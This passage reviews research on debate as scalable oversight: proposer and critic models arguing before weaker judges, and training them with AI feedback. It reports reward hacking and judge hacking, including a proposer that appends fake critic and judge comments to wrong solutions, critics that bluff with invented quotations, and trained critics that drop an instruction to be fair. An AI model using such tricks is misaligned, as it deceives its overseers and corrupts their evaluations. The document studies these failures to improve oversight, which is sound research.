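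Researchers were using models as critics well before these experiments. As Elasky and colleagues recount, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics.

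The May study tests whether a critic can do the same for a weaker model acting as judge. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic examines it and declares whether it agrees. Neither can change position afterwards. They then exchange two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the earlier set. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The table shows how often each critic and judge was right about the proposer's solution, calculated from the paper's error rates. The number of tasks differs slightly between some columns.

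| Debaters and judge | Task | Critic | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 90.9% | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 78.1% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 89.4% | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 79.8% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% |
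| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer incorrect solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly accepted a solution on 18.3% of the puzzles after consultancy and on 8.3% after debate. In all three pairings where debate did better, the rate at which judges rejected correct solutions changed by less than three percentage points.

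Elasky and colleagues mainly report a different measure, macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores on correct and wrong solutions. Debate gained 14 to 16 points on this measure in the three successful pairings. A commenter under *when does debate help a weak judge* worried that macro-F1 overstates debate's advantage, because judges accept more solutions after consultancy and the measure gives lower scores to judges that favour one verdict. The experimenters replied with results on several other measures, including plain accuracy, and debate kept its lead in the same three pairings.

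### Two conditions for a gain

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The table supports the first condition. The critics in the successful pairings were 11 to 15 points more accurate than a judge who saw only the solution. The gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge, and the weaker Qwen critic was barely more accurate.

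To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which it had:

| Judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Solution and first critique only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
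| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The last two judges checked less when a critic was present, as if the critic had relieved them of the job.

In one programming problem, the critic's objection led the judge to a check that exposed an error. The task was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program ruled out only totals smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge then tried a tree of three nodes, found that its subtree sizes add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program because it would accept a total of 3.

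In another problem, the critic was right that the solution was incorrect, but the gpt-oss-20B judge dismissed the objection. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic identified this input but misstated the program's output. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

These examples make the explanation plausible, but the evidence is limited. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it cannot show whether either would be enough alone. No person checked the ratings of the judges' reasoning, and one judge came from the same model family as the rater.

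The checking rates also cover only correct verdicts. A June update to *when does debate help a weak judge* reports that, for the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the experimenters suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's verdict without checking it.

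A judge can put a lot of effort into checking the wrong thing. In 89% to 100% of the false positives on the puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the proposer had applied it correctly. This is like a code reviewer confirming that a patch does what its author says without asking whether it fixes the bug.

In the successful pairings, judges were about as accurate after a debate as their critics, so a developer could have done nearly as well by accepting the critic's stance without a judge. Relying on the critic works while it is trying to be right, but debate is supposed to help supervise models that may not be. A judge who mostly follows the critic gives little protection against a bad critic.

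### How much depends on the judge

The gain also shrinks when the judge gets stronger. Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen code debates to a judge as large as the debaters and tried two sets of instructions with each judge. The original instructions told the judge to work through an example itself and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. They also set a burden of proof. The judge needed a specific failing input to reject a solution and was to lean towards accepting it when in doubt. The shorter instructions left all of this out. The table shows how far debate led consultancy in macro-F1:

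| | Original instructions | Shorter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge (35B) | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Larger judge (122B) | 3.3 points | 1.9 points, possibly chance |

Debate scored between 83 and 85 in all four cases. Its lead over consultancy shrank because consultancy improved, so half of the original 14-point lead came from instructions that made consultancy worse. With gpt-oss, the shorter instructions lowered scores in every format, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required form. The test removed all the clauses at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the default in favour of the proposer.

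The choice of baseline also matters in mathematics. The June update adds three pairings on competition mathematics, and two of them showed gains from debate over consultancy. But the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, 68.2 after consultancy and 74.6 after debate, so the critic in that pairing did little more than undo the harm from the proposer's speeches. Only the stronger Qwen pairing did better with debate than with the solution alone.

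The May study has no two-proposer debate, so none of this compares two proposers with a proposer and a critic. The closest condition was a preliminary control for the amount of computation, in which two consultants separately solved the same programming problem and defended their solutions. Compared with a single consultant, macro-F1 rose from 69.5 to 71.7 in the stronger Qwen pairing, which could be due to chance, and fell from 69.4 to 63.8 in the weaker one. Adding a second defended solution did not substitute for a critic, but the consultants never saw each other's work.

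Debate did better in the later study, after the experimenters dropped the second proposer, but that change may not explain the improvement. The February study already included debates with one proposer and a critic who could agree, and those mostly lost to consultancy too. The experimenters also changed the models, the tasks and the main measure between the studies, so better critics and cleaner tests could account for the improvement on their own.

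### Whether rebuttals help the judge

In the May study, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the two rounds of speeches and showed judges only the solution and the critic's opening, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of tasks and were just as accurate. A single critique was also cheaper. With the Claude models, it cost $0.76 per puzzle, compared with about $1.55 for a full debate.

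This seems to conflict with the economic argument for letting a proposer answer an attack, but the incentives differ. In Fluet and Lanzi's model of cross-examination, the reply protects honest evidence from misleading questions. Their cross-examiner is rewarded for making evidence look bad, while these critics could agree with a sound solution and still win. On the puzzles, the critics objected to a correct solution in less than 2% of cases, so a reply had few mistaken objections to correct.

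The weaker Qwen pairing is a better test, because its critic objected to correct code in 10.7% of cases. There, the speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. The share of cases in which the judge rejected correct code fell from 11.4% to 7.5%, as the economic model would predict. But because this judge could not tell a sound defence from an unsound one, the share in which it accepted wrong code rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, which cancelled the gain.

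The rules may also have limited what the speeches could achieve, because the critic could not change its stance. In one puzzle, the Claude critic worked out the right answer but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated the mistake, and it had nothing to gain from admitting the error. A second round might be more useful if critics could withdraw an objection.

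Rebuttals can matter more when researchers use the judge's verdicts to select solutions. The experiments in *debate with self play best of n optimization* generated many solutions to each problem and favoured those the judge rated highly. Adding a rebuttal raised the share of selected solutions that were correct on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. This share measures the quality of the proposer's work, which can improve even when a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of solutions do not.

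### Should the critic have to disagree?

Many earlier experiments required the second debater to oppose the first. An old objection, raised in online discussions of debate, is that this arrangement would undermine itself if it worked. If training makes the proposer's answers reliable, the opponent must defend a wrong answer most of the time, and the judge learns to discount the opponent's arguments. The proposer can then win with a false answer, so it loses its incentive to be honest.

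Giving both debaters the same role does not easily solve this. Two copies of a model will often give the same answer to an open question, which leaves nothing to debate. A rule that pushes both away from their preferred answer would tend to make both wrong, which was the hardest case for the judges in the February study. Developers could skip questions on which the debaters agree, but then the debaters would not be penalized for mistakes they share. Developers could assign sides on yes-or-no questions, but the best answer to many of these is "it depends". They could also hide from the judge which debater answered first, but the debaters might then start arguing about that.

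Letting the critic agree is a simpler solution, because the judge can then learn something from the fact that the critic objected, even before reading the objection. In Elasky and colleagues, about 26% of the stronger Qwen pairing's programs were wrong. The chance that a program was wrong was 85% when the critic objected and 9% when it agreed. If the critic had been required to object every time, an objection alone would have left the chance at 26%.

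The objection is weaker when a judge can check what the critic says. A specific input that crashes a patch is good evidence even from a reviewer who is usually wrong. The objection applies mainly to judges who judge a claim by who makes it, but the June figures suggest that many do.

A critic that is allowed to agree may approve bad work. The critics in the May study endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions they saw, and the Claude critic passed about half of the wrong puzzle answers. A critic told to object would have objected to all of them, but also to every correct answer. The debate between Ana and Ben involves the same trade-off, since the reliability of a verdict based on the critic's silence depends on how much the critic knows.

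The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also objected more broadly to critics who may agree. Without opposed interests, the commenter wrote, the arrangement "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning one model helping another to mark work. The commenter thought scalable oversight needs evidence about debaters who are trying to defeat each other. The experimenters accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they also wanted to test zero-sum debates under training. They had chosen the cooperative version partly to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, since neither setup then forces a model to argue for something it does not believe. The commenter is right about the limits of the results, which show that a capable second opinion can help a weak judge but not what happens when the second model gains by defeating the first.

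### Reading confidence from a proposer and a critic

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended that experimenters make each debater's uncertainty explicit, for example by reading the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) looked at whether such probabilities are equally informative for both roles. The proposer, which they call the "Constructor", argues for a position. The critic, or "Auditor", looks for errors and gaps in that argument and has to cite evidence of its own. A third model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

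The experiments so far cover only the marking of student essays, although the framework also covers mathematics and factual questions. GPT-4o-mini played both roles. The constructor argued that an essay deserved a mark in a certain range, and the auditor challenged that reading. GPT-5-mini then rated each role's reasoning on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence from the essay. It also flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence.

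When the constructor assigned higher probabilities to its own words, its reasoning tended to get better ratings. The average correlation was 0.335 for the constructor and 0.177 for the auditor. The probabilities were also better at identifying the constructor's serious failures than the auditor's. Given a random flawed response and a random sound one, a score based on the model's confidence ranked them correctly about 80% of the time for the constructor and 63% for the auditor, compared with 50% for guessing.

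Keramati and colleagues suggest that someone building a case follows a fairly predictable path, while a critic chooses among many possible complaints. A critic's wording would then be harder to predict even when the criticism is sound. If so, developers who use the probability of a debater's wording to decide when to trust it would get less help with the critic, whose objections a weak judge is most likely to accept without checking.

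The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because each is the strongest the researchers found after trying many ways of summarising the probabilities. The auditor was told to challenge the constructor, so the gap might be smaller for a critic that could agree. The experiment did not test two debaters with the same role or measure whether the final marks were right. It shows that one signal of confidence works differently in the two roles, at least for one small model marking essays. Prover-estimator debate needs an estimate of whether claims are true, which is different from the probability of a sentence's wording.

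## What proposer and critic learn when they are trained

None of the debaters in those experiments learned from the judge's verdicts. Training could change how they behave, especially if the critic's reward depends on getting solutions rejected.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. When another model gives the scores, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. It doesn't need an answer key, so developers can use it for tasks that lack one, such as summarising long documents.

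Random mistakes by the judge mostly slow learning. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because the model can learn the pattern. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 30% of faulty ones, but 95% of faulty patches that come with a note saying "all tests passed". A model that cannot fix the bug more than triples its average score by adding the note, and then scores higher than an honest model that submits a correct patch without one. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

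A critic could tell the judge that nobody ran the tests. But the critic learns from the same verdicts, so it can also discover the judge's weaknesses, such as a tendency to believe long or emphatic objections.

### A proposer and a critic trained on mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Google DeepMind model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both proposer and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held out from training. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

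Each debate had three steps:

1. The proposer reasoned in private and then wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.

The proposer's reward, *r*, was the share of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards added up to 1, so the contest was effectively zero-sum. Each role supplied about half of each training batch, and both halves updated the same model.

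Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training the proposer. In one, the judge gave the reward without hearing from a critic. In the other, the reward came from an answer key, which shows roughly how well a perfect judge would do. In the runs with a judge, they used the answer key only to measure results.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
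|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is uncertain because the answer-key result comes from a single run. If the true value of that result were 75.9%, the lower end of the published interval, the critic would have closed about 65% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

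The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic. Developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they cannot simply stop training at the peak.

To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

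MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP counts right answers that the judge accepts, TN wrong answers that it rejects, FP wrong answers that it accepts and FN right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. For example, suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.73. If the proposer learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.94 and the coefficient drops to 0.34, although the proposer solves no more problems than before.

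In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Some of that stability may come from a lower learning rate. Kenton and colleagues cut the rate to a quarter for the debates to keep training with two roles stable, and a model that changes more slowly may also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show the effect of the lower rate alone.

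Hacking also began sooner when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few. If so, a model can learn to hack from a few problems and use the same trick on the rest.

### What the proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer began adding comments to its solutions, pretending to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

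In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is already typed, and the task is to count the typing orders possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be the first one typed. Each of the first seven letters could then be typed already or still be waiting, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the waiting letters are typed. If *k* of the first seven letters are waiting, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible pile gives 704. The proposer followed its wrong answer with imaginary remarks from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

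When a critic was present, the proposer did not develop these habits. It still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty instead of solving it.

### What the critic learned

The critic's more useful strategy was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified. In one problem, the proposer worked out a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic replied, in fewer than 100 words, that at this limit an equation that needed three positive roots would have only one real root. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

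The critic also learned to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it hardly ever did.

The critic's default prompt told it to do the opposite. The prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", said, "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost," and told it to confirm correct solutions. A second prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic never to suggest that it was correct. After training, critics behaved the same way with either prompt.

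The rewards explain why. If the solution is correct and the critic says so, all eight votes may go to the proposer, and the critic earns nothing. If it quibbles and changes one vote, it earns 0.125. Over many debates, even such small gains teach the model to ignore the instruction to be fair. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested rarely objected to sound puzzle solutions, but they had not been trained to win rejections. A protocol that tells the critic to be fair therefore also needs rewards that do not penalize fairness.

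Training also overrode bad instructions. In another experiment, the prompt told the proposer to hide a mistake in its solution and finish with a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in the solution. With further training, its accuracy recovered to about the same peak as with the normal prompt, with or without a critic, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues say this is a mild test, since a model that learned bad aims in training might not drop them as easily as one that only read them in a prompt.

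### Word limits

Debate produced these results only with a limit on the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them.

The critic was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words and lost reward in proportion to any excess. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy held up.

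The limit makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake. A critic can name a crashing input in 50 words, but it may need several hundred to show why a long proof fails. The researchers want a restriction that leaves room for such explanations. It is also unclear how developers would choose the limit for a task without an answer key. They could see that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but not whether the solutions it criticized were wrong.

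### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To see how much depended on the judge, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors.

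Letting the proposer give a rebuttal helped when the judge was weakened. This judge was most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with only the solution. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

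This agrees with the economic argument that a reply protects honest evidence from a misleading attack. In one debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at the proposer's calculus without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer answered that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. But the proposer also used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, so the judge may have done better partly because it now heard exaggeration from both sides.

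### How well the critic could have done

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, possibly because the model could not recognise wrong answers. To test this, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for deciding correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

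The model could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones better than it could convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. The rules also made persuasion harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a faulty argument can still end in a right answer. After the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself, which reduces the benefit of having a critic.

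### When accuracy improves and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Their proposer also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge hacking got worse as training went on.

These two outcomes are compatible, because the proposer learns from differences between its own attempts at a problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic later reduces these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training still pushes the proposer towards right solutions. Developers may be able to tolerate this if they plan to discard the critic and the judge after training,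 but if they also plan to use the judge to screen the proposer's work, they will lose most of the right solutions.

Kenton and colleagues think the difference arose because the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its easier problems, which led them to handicap it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). Bluffing may well be easier than checking for a critic with little room to reason. But the studies also differed in their models, judges and training methods, and nobody has varied the reasoning limit alone.

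### Does the critic need training?

The experiments in *debate with self play best of n optimization* suggest that an untrained critic provides most of the benefit. The researchers imitated training by selecting from a large pool of responses without changing the model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each solution was right.

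Suppose the proposer draws *n* solutions from a pool of *N* and keeps the one the judge rates highest. The chance that it keeps the solution ranked *k*, where *N* is the best rank, is

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being picked in one draw and about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of being picked at least once in ten. Raising the number of draws, *n*, therefore imitates stronger training of the proposer. The researchers strengthened the critic in the same way, by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating.

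Without a critic, stronger selection on programming problems raised the judge's ratings but lowered the proportion of solutions that worked. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming, puzzles or formal proofs. Extra thinking text for the proposer, equal in length to the longest debates, did not account for the gains on programming and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

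A follow-up by one of the researchers compared two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's ratings over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique did little, except on programming problems when a rebuttal was included.

One of the published examples suggests why the most damaging critique may not be the best. The task was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer's program used the formula *N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1), which is wrong but fits the sample case. One critique gave the answer for two arms of length 1 as 6, which matches the formula, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A more damaging critique gave 4 for the same case and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. The correct answer is 5, since the first move reaches one tip and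 reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The second critique led to the right verdict, but its arithmetic was also wrong, and the judge had no room to check it because it had to reply with a single word.

This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary tests that fixed critics from outside models did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The strength of the training may explain the difference. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts mild pressure on the proposer, while a long training run gives it time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Selection also treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal a trick that the model learns on one problem and uses on the next.

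The evidence from selection is also limited. The main results cover only 28 questions, and the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so a modest benefit from a better critic could have gone unnoticed. The debaters wrote without private reasoning, and critics often claimed several flaws that didn't exist before reaching a real one. By then the judge had reason to doubt them.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

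In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate, using questions about passages of several thousand words. The proposer and the estimator began as separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Each debate started from the claim that a certain answer was correct, and stronger commercial models checked the last subclaim.

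The estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one). It was updated every round and the proposer every fifth round, in line with the theorists' advice to update the estimator more often. Training produced little improvement. The estimator's scores fluctuated, its accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model its estimates were all near 0.5. The subclaims in that debate drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model barely changed.

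Guan and Hou blame an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that rewards that favour honesty in theory don't produce honest behaviour in ordinary training. They say the failure is structural and not a result of the models' size, but their own results make this hard to establish. Under the original rules, a proposer that knows whether the subclaim is true can call an estimate of 0.5 too low or too high and gain 0.5 at the human check. A proposer that earns nothing against an opponent that gives this estimate probably doesn't know which subclaims are true, or hasn't learned to use what it knows. Either could easily happen with a small model reading a long passage.

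Guan and Hou list the small models among the likely causes, along with debates too shallow to contain the long arguments in which flaws can go unnoticed. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds, so they could not easily test anything larger. Their version of the game also left out part of the original. The estimator gave no joint probabilities for the subclaims, so they could not apply the consistency check described earlier, and they trained it on labelled subclaims instead of on the proposer's losses.

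Guan and Hou also announced comparisons with a model that answers directly and with the older recursive debate, but they reported no scores for either and no final accuracy for their own method. Their experiment therefore shows that small models do not learn this protocol easily, but it does not show whether they would learn a simpler one better. Guan and Hou sensibly recommend first teaching the estimator to give accurate probabilities on a fixed set of clear subclaims, and only then training the two models against each other.

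### Training debaters in mirrored roles

Debaters with identical duties can also improve through training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to defend opposite answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to give realistic probabilities, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Radhakrishnan's earlier attempt to train debaters, in 2023, had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

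At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each. Training then made the speech with the higher estimate more likely, by an amount that depended on the difference between the two estimates. If the estimates were 80% and 60%, the model learned to prefer the first speech about 80% of the time.

The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, although nobody rewarded them for raising it. After training, the debaters also used 96% more quoted words. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge became no more useful to it. The consultant tended to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first.

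In this experiment, mirrored debaters became more specific with training, and the repetition came from the model that had no opponent. The conditions favoured the debaters, because they could quote from a hidden text, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Their replies to each other seem to have mattered little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's speeches. One-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, worked as well as two-turn debates.

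### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained both rival proposers and a proposer-critic pair on the same tasks. The 4-point gain in Arnesen and colleagues' study and the 2-point gain from adding a critic in mathematics are on different measures. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers and counted how often the judge chose the right one, while Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer and counted how often that answer was right.

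The closest thing to a test of rival proposers is a small experiment in an appendix by Kenton and colleagues. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a wrong solution would be easier to spot next to a correct one. The proposer hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Neither solution came with arguments against the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether rivals who could criticise each other's work would have exposed the hacking.
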